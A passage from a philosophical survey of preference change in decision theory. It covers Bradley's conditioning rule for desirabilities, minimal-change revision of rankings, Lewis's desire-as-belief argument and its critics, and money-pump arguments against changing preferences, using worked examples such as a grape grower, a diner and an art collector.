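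V′(X) = V(X) + Σᵢ [V′(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)] × P(Aᵢ given X)

For the summer, the new desirability is 4.2 + 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × 6 = 0.6. The change affects other propositions through what she takes them to indicate about whether her daughter will take over. She doesn't regard the price of diesel as evidence about her daughter's plans, so news about it is as desirable as before. One can picture the revision as subtracting 6 from the utility of every world in which the daughter takes over and adding 6 to the utility of every other world, but the calculation doesn't require worlds.

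Her new values for the cells must average 0 when weighted by her new credences, because the tautology has value 0. She thinks a takeover is as likely as not, so if it is now worth −2, its negation must be worth 2.

Rigidity also prevents her probabilities given A from changing. Her desirabilities given A, weighted by these probabilities, must average 0 too, because A is no news to someone who supposes it. Suppose that, given a takeover, a summer at home has a desirability of 2 and its absence −0.5. These average 0 only if the summer has a probability of 0.2 given a takeover, as 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0. If neither desirability changes, the probability cannot change either. Bradley proves that this holds in general. When a proposition makes no difference to her given A, he finds its probability by combining it with propositions that do.

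It follows that her change of heart cannot really be a change of belief about what a takeover would bring. If she had come to think that running a vineyard would make her daughter lonely, her credence in loneliness given a takeover would have risen, and rigidity would have failed. This inference requires her preferences to determine her credences. Bradley ensures this by assuming that her preferences are unbounded, which brings its own difficulties.

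### When rigidity is plausible

An agent who supposes that A is true has already allowed for A's contribution to the value of X. Bradley argues that her evaluation of X given A should therefore not depend on how strongly she believes A. The argument seems just as good when her liking for A changes. For example, the grower can enjoy her daughter's company in July regardless of what she hopes will happen in ten years.

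Bradley does not think the argument is conclusive, because conditional credences can also change. If he gathers that someone is going to take the bus, he may infer that the person knows the bus is reliable, and become less confident that they will be late given that they take it. And if someone learns that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it, the experience will probably affect more than the beliefs that follow from the snake's presence.

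Rigidity can also fail because of the reason an agent's desires change. Suppose the grower no longer wants her daughter to take over because she has come to care about her daughter's independence. She may then also dislike a summer at home, at least if it is the first step to a life spent there. Say that V(X given A) falls from 2 to −1, while V(X given not-A) stays at 1. A summer at home now has a desirability of 0.8 × (−1 − 2) + 0.2 × (1 + 2) = −1.8. If she had relied on rigidity, she would have calculated 0.6 and mistakenly treated a summer at home as good news.

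I suspect this kind of failure is common in the changes that matter most to people. In Dietrich and List's model, when a dimension such as independence begins to motivate someone, it affects every option that differs on that dimension. Options that imply the same cell may also differ on it.

The agent can respond by using a finer partition. If the grower divides the takeover according to whether a summer at home comes first, rigidity may hold for the smaller cells. With finitely many possibilities, any change is a case of generalised conditioning on a fine enough partition, just as any change of credence is a case of Jeffrey conditioning on one. But the grower then has to supply the new value of "summer at home, then a takeover" herself, and she wanted the rule to calculate it.

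It may also be wrong to assume that an agent's credences stay the same when her desirabilities change. In the grower's case the decision is his daughter's, but the lawyer herself decides whether to accept a partnership. If she stops wanting it, she has good reason to think it less likely that she will accept. The rule can handle this, since her new credences P′ need not equal her old credences P. But Bradley doubts that any general rule gives the new credence, because it depends on whether she expects to reconsider, or to find the option closed.

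### The order of revisions

Generalised conditioning is reversible as long as no cell's credence falls to zero. If the grower later wants her daughter to take over as much as she once did, restoring the cells' desirabilities to 4 and −4 also restores the summer's desirability to 4.2.

Two changes in desirability can still give different results depending on their order. Suppose the grower starts out indifferent both to whether her daughter takes over and to whether she buys a house in the village. She gives each a credence of 0.5, and each a credence of 0.8 given the other. She then comes to value the takeover at 2 and its negation at −2. This raises the desirability of buying the house to 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, because buying it is a sign of a takeover. If she next comes to value the house at 2 as well, that increase of 0.8 raises the desirability of the takeover to 2.48. In the reverse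 order, the house ends at 2.48 and the takeover at 2.

Jeffrey conditioning has the same feature and a similar remedy. She can describe each change of heart by how far it moves the cells rather than where they end up. If each change adds 2 to the desirability of a proposition and subtracts 2 from that of its negation, the takeover and the house both finish at 3.2 whichever change comes first, because the shifts add up.

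With beliefs, this kind of description isolates what the experience added. It is less clear that a change of heart has a strength separate from its result. A mother who decides that she will no longer mind what her daughter does has settled on a final value of 0, and the size of the change depends on where she started. If people revise their values in this way, the order of the revisions affects the result, and I see no reason to call one order correct.

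### Revising a ranking by the smallest change

Many changes of preference begin with a change in a single comparison, with no numbers attached. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives the example of a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying the food, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. She can't keep both of her other preferences, because the three together would form a cycle.

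The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson modeled such cases by adapting AGM, a theory of belief change named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. In AGM, a thinker accepts a new sentence and changes as little else as consistency permits. In Hansson's model, the agent adopts the new preference and chooses the consistent ranking that differs least from her old one, measured by the pairwise preferences that change. She can also specify which preferences to give up last.

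Three rankings put the Chinese restaurant above the Afghan one. The table compares these rankings by Hansson's measure and by two measures that Grüne-Yanoff constructs for the Bayesian model. The last column is for the case where the restaurants are equally far apart in value.

| New ranking, best first | Preferences reversed | Restaurants that need a new value | Total places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
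| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 | 2 | 4 |

On Hansson's measure, the diner should not reverse her whole ranking, but either of the other two results is acceptable. Bradley's rule does not help her choose among the three, because the restaurants are the cells of the partition, and for a cell the rule returns only the value she put in.

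This is the basis of Grüne-Yanoff's first two criticisms. He considers the Bayesian model unrealistic because it starts with new desirabilities for a whole partition, when someone with preferences over 23 lunch dishes may have changed her mind about only two. He adds that the model leaves out an important mechanism, because the agent must settle how a single reversal affects the rest of her ranking before she can apply the rule.

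Both points are correct, but Hansson's model has the opposite limitation. Suppose a friend suggests meeting near the station, where most of the restaurants are Chinese. Once the diner has evaluated the three cuisines, Bradley's rule can give the new value of that suggestion, but Hansson's measure cannot because it uses no credences. One could combine the two by using Hansson's method to settle the order of the cells and then Bradley's to extend the result to other propositions. Grüne-Yanoff hopes that Bayesians will add a model of the initial reversal, and he grants that their theory contains relevant information about strength of desire and belief that Hansson's lacks.

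His third criticism is that the Bayesian model ignores information in the agent's existing preferences, both about how similar two rankings are and about where her preferences have gaps. He argues that similarity matters because she should not give up preferences unnecessarily. Revising them takes effort, they preserve the results of past reasoning that she may have forgotten, and her plans and sense of who she is depend on some stability.

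These are good reasons to avoid needless change, but it does not follow that the best revision reverses the fewest preferences. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants have the same Pakistani chef. Anyone who now prefers the Chinese restaurant to one of them probably has reason to prefer it to both. Grüne-Yanoff thinks this could justify reversing the whole ranking. I think the shared chef favours "Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi" instead, which puts the Chinese restaurant first and keeps her preference between the other two. That would break Hansson's tie. But as Grüne-Yanoff admits, Hansson's model cannot easily include the condition that if one preference changes, another must change with it.

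The argument from gaps concerns someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has never compared A with C. If she reverses the second preference and then the first, she prefers C to B and B to A. Someone who had also preferred A to C would have to deal with that preference too, and two revisions would be equally small for her. Bradley can represent incomplete preferences by a set of desirability functions, but every function that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so he cannot represent the missing comparison. A Bayesian can reply that he should not be able to, since the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms require transitivity. Grüne-Yanoff has to weaken transitivity to a ban on cycles to make his point. Still, the example shows that people may find it easier to abandon a preference they have never explicitly formed.

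Finally, he argues that adding a measure of similarity to the Bayesian model could make its results misleading. With four options, moving the best to the bottom requires only one new value, so it is among the smallest changes by that count, although it reverses three preferences. Measuring the total distance moved also gives odd results, since it does not distinguish between the three rankings in the table. But Bayesians could instead weight each reversed preference by its strength. If the diner's original values were 10 for Afghan, 9 for Bangladeshi and 1 for Chinese, she could put the Bangladeshi restaurant first by giving up a preference worth 1 point. Putting the Chinese restaurant first would mean giving up one worth 8. These revisions are equal by Hansson's count, and the difference does not show in Grüne-Yanoff's examples because he spaces the options evenly.

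Minimal change can fail to restore someone's original preferences when she changes her mind and then changes it back. Suppose the diner settles on the ranking "Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan" and later returns to preferring Afghan food to Chinese. The smallest revision swaps just those two, giving "Bangladeshi, Afghan, Chinese". She originally preferred the Afghan restaurant to the Bangladeshi one but no longer does, though nothing has happened to count against that preference. Bradley's rule would return her to her original values, provided she restored every cell.

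More recent work suggests that the two approaches are compatible. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues keep Hansson's aim of consistency with minimal change but let the agent reason from partial preferences and respond to possibilities she had not foreseen. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* describes a theory in which the agent keeps the preferences she trusts more and revises the rest. *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* finds that, under suitable conditions, an agent with precise credences who makes minimal changes to her preferences will update by Bayesian conditioning.

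Neither approach determines whether the grower should stop wanting her daughter to take over. If she gives the takeover a desirability of −2, Bradley's rule gives a summer at home 0.6, whether she changed her mind after months of thought about her daughter's happiness or after a blow to the head. Either way, her new desirabilities obey the averaging rule, just as her old ones did. They would still obey it if she reversed her view of the takeover every week, and she would also satisfy rigidity as long as her conditional desirabilities stayed the same.

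## Whether desires can be beliefs about what is good

The grower's weekly reversals would be easier to criticise if wanting a takeover were the same as believing that a takeover would be good. Each reversal would then be a change of belief, and the coherence conditions on credences would apply to it directly. The philosopher David Lewis argued that standard decision theory rules out equating desires with beliefs about what is good, first in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and then, with a simpler proof, in *Desire as belief II* (1996).

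Lewis was defending David Hume's view that no belief has to bring a desire with it, even in a perfectly rational person. He argued against the desire-as-belief thesis, according to which a rational agent desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. What is good, in this sense, may depend on what the agent wants. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that "A is good" can be read as "A would satisfy my considered desires", and that Lewis's argument, if it works, counts just as much against that version of the thesis.

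### Lewis's argument

Let A be the proposition that the grower's daughter takes over the vineyard, and let A° (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that it would be good if she did. Lewis measures desirability on a scale from 0 to 1, so that it can match a credence. The thesis is then

V(A) = P(A°)

The equation must hold for every credence function the agent may reach by rational learning, and A° must be the same proposition throughout. If the equation held now but failed after the agent learned something, its holding now would be a coincidence.

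Lewis's second premise is Invariance, the assumption that learning A does not change how desirable A is. If V_A and P_A stand for the agent's attitudes after she learns A, this means that V_A(A) = V(A). The third premise is that she learns by Bayesian conditioning, so that P_A(A°) = P(A° given A). Since the thesis still holds after she learns A, V_A(A) must also equal P_A(A°). Together these give

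P(A°) = V(A) = V_A(A) = P_A(A°) = P(A° given A)

The grower's credence that a takeover would be good must therefore equal her credence that it would be good given that it happens. This makes A and A° probabilistically independent, and they must stay independent whatever she learns.

Suppose the grower gives A and A° a credence of 0.5 each and initially treats them as independent. A friend who knows her daughter well then says, "If she doesn't take over, it will be a pity." If the grower takes this as certain, she learns "A or A°", meaning that either her daughter will take over or it would be good if she did. The last column of the table shows the result if the friend had instead said, "If she does take over, it will be a mistake", which rules out A and A° both being true.

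| | Before | After "A or A°" | After "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A° | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A only | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A° only | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Credence in A° | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Credence in A° given A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Under the thesis, the takeover has a desirability of 2/3 after the first remark. But if the grower learned that it would happen, her credence in A° would fall to 1/2, and the takeover's desirability would fall with it, contrary to Invariance. The example requires only that she is uncertain about both propositions and gives some credence to both being false.

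Lewis's 1988 proof used Jeffrey conditioning and more algebra. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain that when credences shift across a partition, the credence in A° is a linear function of the shift, while the desirability of A is a ratio of two such functions. The two sides of the equation therefore differ in all but trivial cases. Hájek and Pettit add that requiring them only to be nearly equal or proportional would not help, because the gap can be large and in either direction.

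A radical probabilist does not think that all learning is conditioning, but this gives her little reason to reject the third premise. Lewis needs only some cases in which conditioning is a rational response to news. Radical probabilism allows such cases, and the friend's remark could be one of them.

### Changing the equation or the meaning of "good"

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replaced the credence in A° with a conditional one:

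V(A) = P(A° given A)

Lewis's argument does not affect this version. The last row of the table stays at 1/2 after the friend's first remark, and learning A would not change it, because conditioning on A a second time has no effect. This version also makes sense of the example. The remark makes the grower more confident that a takeover would be good, but only by ruling out cases in which it does not happen and would not have been good. It gives her no reason to expect more from a takeover that does happen. The drawback is that she can be 2/3 confident that a takeover would be good and still desire it only to degree 1/2.

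Lewis replied that Price's version amounts to something stronger. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) reconstructs this as the equation V(A) = P(G given A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Lewis found no contradiction in the equation, but he called it "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". It would make all rational people measure outcomes against the same G, so two people with the same evidence and the same initial credences could not want different things. Campbell answers that each person may have her own G.

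Even so, if one person's G never changes, she has a fixed utility function. V(A) is then the expected value of a function that is 1 in every world where G is true and 0 in all others. She can revise her beliefs about what would bring G about, but that is only a derived change, like the lawyer's when she found out how partners spend their days.

Campbell also claims that Lewis's proof fails by its own standards. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially good that a good state of affairs obtains, so by the thesis H has desirability 1 and its negation has desirability 0. By the averaging rule, the desirability of the tautology is then P(H). Once the agent has learned A, the tautology and A are equally desirable, so by Invariance V(A) = P(H given A). The thesis therefore implies that P(A°) = P(H given A). Campbell concludes that A° is really a conditional,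 and that Lewis was wrong to treat A and A° as separate propositions that can overlap in any proportion.

This seems to weaken the thesis further. Lewis argued in 1976 that no proposition can have a credence that always matches a given conditional credence. Campbell replies that this result is controversial and that an argument based on it would be different from the one he is attacking. But if A° is a proposition, the grower can learn "A or A°", and her credences will then change as the table shows.

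Hájek and Pettit keep Lewis's equation but let A° stand for different propositions as the agent's state of mind changes. For example, on the theory that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, "a takeover would be good" means roughly "I approve of a takeover", so its content depends on the speaker's attitudes. After the friend's remark, the grower has a credence of 2/3 in the proposition the sentence used to express. But the sentence may now express a different proposition, and her credence in that one may still equal V(A).

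Lewis had anticipated this reply and considered it too easy. If an agent's credences cover the right range of numbers, some proposition will always have a credence equal to V(A), whether or not it has anything to do with goodness. Hájek and Pettit respond that established ethical theories can specify which proposition it is. For instance, a consequentialist may hold that the right option for someone is the one that maximises expected goodness, given her credences. What "right" picks out then changes with her credences.

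A more serious difficulty, which Lewis had raised about a similar treatment of conditionals, concerns disagreement and changes of mind. Suppose the lawyer said at thirty that a partnership would be good, and says after her illness that it would not. If each statement reports her attitude at the time, she has not contradicted herself. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they are alike can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that someone has made a mistake. That may work for two colleagues, but the dispute here is over whether the lawyer's attitudes should stay the same over time. Conditioning does not help either, because it moves credence among fixed propositions and provides no rule for which proposition "good" should express next.

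### Restricting what the agent learns, or rejecting Invariance

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep A° fixed and show that the thesis is consistent with Invariance if the agent learns only purely factual propositions. They describe each world as a pair of a factual state, which settles all the physical facts, and an evaluative state, which settles what is good. The agent's credence in a world is the product of her credences in the two states. Learning a purely factual proposition therefore leaves her credences about value unchanged, so A and A° remain independent. The friend's remark concerns both what will happen and what would be good, so it is not purely factual.

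Bradley and List think Invariance loses its appeal where facts and values are correlated. They imagine people evaluating athletes by their results in a decathlon. Someone who is slow over 100 metres but good at the high jump will hope that the correct standard of athleticism favours jumpers. If she learned she would run a fast 100 metres, she might instead hope for one that favours sprinters. How she evaluates a world that includes a particular standard thus depends on what she expects to happen.

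A drawback of Bradley and List's construction is that no fact can be evidence about what is good. Months of boredom as acting partner cannot lower the lawyer's credence that a partnership is good. A discovery about what partners do cannot lower it either, although it should certainly affect how much she wants to become one. Bradley and List therefore think the thesis is least objectionable when it covers only complete factual descriptions, such as a partnership with every detail filled in. The desirability of "a partnership" in general can then change with her beliefs about the details. But her evaluation of a complete description could change only if she learned something evaluative, and the model includes no account of how anyone does that.

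Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance itself. Lewis had supported it by considering the most specific ways A could be true. Each such case must include a hypothesis about what is good, so a person can evaluate the case by that hypothesis rather than by their own opinion. For example, Lewis said he would highly value a case in which pain was the sole good and everyone was about to suffer it forever, while giving the case negligible credence. Bradley and Stefánsson object that a case specific enough for this purpose must also settle whether it is good that pain is good, and so on, until it includes a claim about its own goodness. A person can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that such self-describing propositions exist.

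Their other objection is that Invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's theory. If the tautology always has the same desirability, then a proposition takes on that desirability once the agent is certain of it, as the news about Alder Park did. Bradley and Stefánsson compare this with measuring a desire by what someone would give up to satisfy it, since nobody would give up anything to make a proposition true if it already was.

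This objection depends on resetting the scale after each piece of news. If the grower keeps the value of every world fixed, learning that a takeover will happen changes neither the values she averages nor their relative weights, so Invariance holds and Lewis's proof succeeds. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that the desirability of the tautology could be allowed to vary, but they consider this a non-standard interpretation of Jeffrey.

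Keeping the original thesis without Invariance also has an odd consequence. Suppose a takeover has a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 0.75, while its negation has a desirability of 0.25, so that the tautology has a desirability of 0.5. When the grower learns that the takeover will happen, its desirability falls to 0.5, and by the thesis so does her credence that it is good. She has to become less confident that the takeover is good merely because she has learned that it will happen. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that her ranking of worlds can stay the same and that only the numbers representing it change. That is a fair point about desirabilities, whose zero is arbitrary, but a fall in credence from 0.75 to 0.5 is a real loss of confidence.

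Bradley and Stefánsson do not want to keep the original thesis anyway, and their counterexample to it does not use Invariance. Suppose someone's friends Ann and Bob fall overboard and may drown. She is 99% confident that saving Ann would be good, and equally confident about Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, so she would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. By the thesis, her credence that saving both would be good would have to be 1.98. To keep it at or below 1, her credence that saving Ann would be good could not exceed 0.5, and with six friends in the water it could not exceed 1/6. She could instead hold that saving both is only slightly more desirable than saving one, but most people who had saved Ann would still take considerable risks to save Bob.

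The example also counts against versions of the thesis that measure desirability by what an act would cause. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) separately argues that such versions offer no easy way around Lewis's proof. The underlying problem in the sailing case is that a credence in "A is good" measures how sure someone is that A is good, not how good she thinks it is.

### Utility as an uncertain quantity

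Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational agent desires something to the degree that she expects good from it. In symbols,

V(A) = Σᵢ i × P(Gᵢ given A)

where Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i. The agent can now be almost certain that it would be good to save Ann and almost certain that it would be twice as good to save both friends. The conditional form also gives Broome's thesis the advantage of Price's version, and it allows any number of degrees of goodness.

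Bradley and Stefánsson show that the equation follows from Jeffrey's averaging rule once worlds are sorted by their desirability. But because conditioning on A does not change credences conditional on A, the equation seems to imply Invariance, which they reject. They conclude that the contents of the Gᵢ must change when the agent learns. Suppose the tautology has desirability 0, and the grower expects her daughter's takeover to be worth 6 if her daughter is content and 2 if she is not. She has equal credence in each, so the takeover has desirability 4. Once she is certain of the takeover, she subtracts 4 from every value, so the two cases are worth 2 and −2 and average 0. "The world is good to degree 2" was true in the worlds where her daughter takes over and is discontented, but it is now true in those where her daughter takes over and is content.

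The shift is harmless here, since every world has moved by the same amount, and one could avoid it by measuring each world against a fixed world. The shift matters more if the grower's ranking of worlds also changes. Bradley and Stefánsson think a believer in objective value can hold the ranking fixed. If it changes, their account has the same problem as Hájek and Pettit's, because her earlier and later beliefs about goodness may concern different propositions.

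Demski's proposal does not depend on any of these theses. An agent can revise her values coherently as long as there are constraints on values like those on beliefs, and two quantities can obey similar constraints without being the same thing. Skyrms's arbitrage argument, for example, applies to the prices of apples as well as to credences, although apples are not propositions. Credences and desirabilities also combine differently. The credence in a disjunction of incompatible propositions is the sum of their credences, while its desirability is the probability-weighted average of their desirabilities. Lewis's proof therefore does not refute the proposal, but its defenders must still justify the constraints on values separately, because they do not follow from the constraints on beliefs.

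It is less clear whether Demski's own model introduces a version of the thesis in a different way. In that model, utility is a logically uncertain variable, U, and the desirability of A is the agent's expectation of U given A. This is Broome's equation with "U = i" in place of Gᵢ. If the grower comes to value a takeover more by working out what the formula for U implies, she has changed a belief, and she could be proved wrong. That is very close to having beliefs about what is good, and Lewis's argument does not refute this version of the thesis, because the credences are conditional and the formula is fixed.

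One can reply that the equation is too weak to show that desires are beliefs. Broome meant it to be acceptable to both followers and opponents of Hume, who disagree about what makes a world good. If the grower's own desires determine how good a world is, "U = 6" describes only how much she wants a certain kind of world. She may know exactly how much she values every world and be uncertain only about which one is actual. Her desirabilities will then satisfy the equation even though she has no uncertainty about value.

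The equation may also cause problems. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions hold together only in trivial cases. If the equation follows from Jeffrey's theory, as Bradley and Stefánsson argue, at least one of those conditions must fail in every non-trivial application of the theory.

The reply works for an agent who is uncertain only about the facts. But Demski's agent can know all the facts she cares about and still not know what the formula implies, so her expectation of U does express a belief about value. It is a belief because U refers to the same quantity before and after she thinks. This is doubtful in the lawyer's case, since her evaluation before her illness was not an estimate of her later one.

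## Whether changing preferences can be exploited

The lawyer's two evaluations of a partnership were not estimates of the same thing, so she can't be accused of getting one wrong. But if her preferences keep changing, people who trade with her may be able to take her money and give her nothing in return. A money pump does this to agents with circular preferences. It is less clear that it works on an agent whose preferences are consistent each day but change from one day to the next.

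### A reversal she did not foresee

Suppose a collector owns a landscape and a dealer owns a portrait. In spring she prefers the portrait and pays $1 to swap. By autumn, to her surprise, she prefers the landscape again and pays another $1 to swap back. She now has the picture she started with and $2 less. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody 2019) begins with a similar case, in which someone pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. Doody grants that this looks foolish.

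Compare a bettor with a credence of 0.6 in a dry harvest. She buys a $60 ticket that pays $100 if the harvest is dry. Then her credence falls to 0.4 and she sells the ticket for $40, losing $20 whether or not the harvest is dry. If a new forecast changed her mind, few people would think she had been irrational at any point.

The collector's loss has the same structure. Both women would have done better to refuse both trades, but neither could have known this when she made the first. Even if the bettor had a reason to change her mind and the collector had none, the loss does not distinguish a reasonable change from an unreasonable one, because a bettor whose credence fell for no reason would lose the same $20.

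Neither trader had a sure profit at the outset. If the bettor's credence had risen to 0.8, the bookmaker could have bought the ticket back only at a loss. If the collector had stayed fond of the portrait, the dealer would have given it up for a landscape and a dollar. A dealer who could predict her tastes better than she could would have an advantage, but Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) excludes such cases, as Demski does for bets on beliefs. In a convincing money pump, the agent knows the whole scheme in advance. An unforeseen reversal is therefore no stronger an objection to changing one's values than to changing one's beliefs.

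Doody uses two imagined game shows to explain why the collector nevertheless looks worse than the bettor. In the first, one box contains a skiing holiday and another contains a beach holiday. The contestant puts a $50 voucher in one of the boxes and then chooses which box to take. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher there, but then changes her mind and goes skiing without it. Her first move was reasonable as long as she thought she was no more likely than not to change her mind. In the second show, a die determines which box contains the holiday she wants. She puts the voucher in the box that has a five-in-six chance of containing it, but the holiday turns out to be in the other box, so she takes that one without the voucher.

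Both contestants made a sensible bet and lost $50. Doody suggests that people judge the first more harshly because she could have hidden the change in her preferences by taking the beach holiday and the voucher. People want to be able to tell a flattering and believable story about themselves, and someone with unstable preferences makes a poor teammate. This is a hypothesis about psychology, and Doody leaves open whether rationality constrains behaviour over time. But if he is right, the feeling that the collector has been irrational is weak evidence that she has.

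### A fall she can see coming

Now suppose the collector knows that she will lose interest in a picture within a month. Today, owning it for good is worth $110 to her, and the dealer is asking $100. After she loses interest, keeping it will be worth only $30 to her, and the dealer will offer $40 for it. If she buys it and then sells it, she will have paid $60 for a month with the picture, and that month is worth $5 to her.

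Whether she makes this mistake depends on how she plans. A naive chooser picks the plan that is best by her present values and starts on it without asking whether she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and plans around it. She uses backward induction, reasoning from the last choice back to the first. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even if she would no longer choose it. Gustafsson traces an early use of backward induction to the mathematician Arthur Cayley in 1875 and cites the economist Robert Strotz's work of the 1950s among later sources. He takes the distinction between naive and sophisticated choice from Robert Pollak and Peter Hammond, and resolute choice from Edward McClennen.

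| Type of chooser | Buys at $100 | Sells at $40 | Net result by today's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | Yes | 5 − 100 + 40 = −55 |
| Sophisticated | No | Does not arise | 0 |
| Resolute | Yes | No | 110 − 100 = 10 |

Only the naive chooser loses money for nothing, even though the sophisticated chooser's values change in the same way. The mistake must therefore be ignoring the change, since the change alone doesn't cause the loss.

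The resolute chooser does best by today's values. But in a month she will have to turn down $40 for a picture worth $30 to her, and it is unclear why she should. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as defences of cyclic preferences. Several of his objections are even stronger when values have changed. If she acts against her preference, she gives up something she cares about for a reason she no longer accepts. She might instead care about sticking to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it are gone.

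The collector might instead make herself unable to sell. Gustafsson traces this idea to Strotz and Hammond. He objects that binding oneself, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast, is a separate option and may have a cost. By the values she has today, the collector should pay up to $10 for a contract that prevents her from reselling the picture. But many people can't get such a contract.

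Gustafsson's objections depend on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, according to which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Someone who thinks a resolution can bind a person as a promise does will reject the principle. There may also be no general answer. Spohn argues in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* that economists' models of foreseen preference change all have the same form, and that the same model can fit two situations in which different strategies are reasonable. The collector, for example, may foresee losing interest because she will see better pictures, or because a snobbish friend will make her ashamed of this one. The table of numbers would be the same in both cases, but it seems reasonable not to buy in the first, and to buy and refuse to sell in the second.

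### When foresight is not enough

A sophisticated chooser can still lose from a change she foresees. *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2013) uses Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman who will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he is a fervent leftist, but he knows he will become an equally fervent rightist. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At both ages he would rather give nothing than give to both sides, because the donations would cancel out.

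At 20 he nevertheless has reason to sign, whatever he does later. If his older self gives nothing, the left gains $50,000, and if his older self gives to the right, the contract offsets that gift. At 60 he has the same kind of reason to give to the right. He ends up giving away all the money to no effect, as he foresaw at 20. Hedden points out that this has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both refuse than if they both cooperate.

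The money pumps in Gustafsson's book do not show whether the nobleman is irrational, because the agents in them never change their preferences. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in revising one's preferences, but he considers this irrelevant to the argument against cyclic preferences. If someone can escape a money pump only by giving up her cyclic preferences, the argument has succeeded.

One of his examples works even against sophisticated choosers. In it, a professor prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A, and currently holds A. The dean lets her pay a small fee to keep A and end the discussion. If she refuses, he will offer her B, and if she refuses that, he will offer her C. She can see that she would accept C at the last step, because she prefers it to A. She would therefore accept B at the step before, because refusing it would leave her with C. So her first choice is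 effectively between B and A less the fee. She prefers A less the fee, so she pays, though she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

A dealer can exploit the collector in a similar way. Suppose she likes her landscape now but knows that in autumn she will want to swap it for the portrait. The dealer offers not to return in autumn if she pays him $1. She pays, although she could have kept the landscape for nothing by refusing both this offer and the swap in autumn.

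The professor differs from the collector in that her preferences conflict with one another at a single time. Gustafsson relies on this difference in replying to Hedden, who had compared the victims of money pumps to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Gustafsson says that those players have different preferences, whereas the professor has the same preferences at every step and knows what she has already done, so we would expect her to be able to coordinate with herself. This seems a good reply in the professor's case, but it gives no reason to think the nobleman irrational, because his preferences at 20 and at 60 differ.

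### Endless reversals and dated goods

Suppose the collector's taste reverses every week, and each time the dealer charges her $1 to swap pictures. After 52 swaps she has the landscape again and is $52 poorer. A bookmaker can collect similar fees from a bettor whose credence never stops swinging, which was an argument that credences should eventually settle. The collector's case differs because each fee gets her a week with the picture she prefers, whereas the bettor gets nothing from her ticket until it pays out.

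Suppose a week with the picture she currently prefers is worth $3 more to her than a week with the other. If she never swapped, she would have the picture she liked less for 26 weeks, a loss worth $78 to her. Paying $52 in fees to swap therefore leaves her $26 better off. If the difference were only $1.50 a week, the loss would be worth $39, and the fees would not be worth paying.

A myopic chooser, who treats each choice as the only one she will ever make, would pay the fees anyway, since $1.50 of enjoyment seems worth $1. A collector with foresight would realise that each swap also leads to another fee the following week, and would refuse unless the difference in enjoyment was worth more than $2. She can therefore stop the losses even if her preference between the pictures keeps changing.

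Drawing conclusions from endless series of trades is also risky. Gustafsson describes an agent who prefers more money to less. A trader offers her one increase after another, and she can stop at any time and keep what she has. But if she accepts every offer, she has to give it all back and pay a penalty, even though each offer looked like an improvement. Nobody would conclude from this that preferring more money is irrational. Gustafsson argues that foresight protects her, because if she expects to accept all the later offers, she should refuse the first.

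The weekly calculation treated the portrait this week and the portrait next week as different goods. Distinguishing goods by date removes many apparent reversals of preference. Someone who trades her skis for a bicycle every spring and trades back every autumn has a constant preference for skis in winter and a bicycle in summer. The discussion of *a confusion about preference orderings* includes a more extreme case, an agent who pays to go from A to B to C and back to A forever. She may like that history of the world, and if her preferences are about whole histories rather than momentary states, they need not contain a cycle.

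Without some limit, redescription could excuse any behaviour. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if rationality does not require a person to be indifferent between them. Outcomes that differ in date usually meet this condition, since nobody has to be indifferent between skis in January and skis in July. He thinks that adding "when I could have had it for nothing" to "the landscape" does not make it a different outcome. By the time the agent can no longer have the landscape for nothing, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost, and he considers it irrational to care about that for its own sake.

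Some reversals remain even when the goods have dates. They can be found by comparing the agent's preferences about the same dated good at two times. In January the skier already wants a bicycle for July, so she has not changed her mind when July comes. But at thirty the lawyer wanted to be a partner at fifty, and after her illness she no longer wanted this.

### Bets that nothing settles

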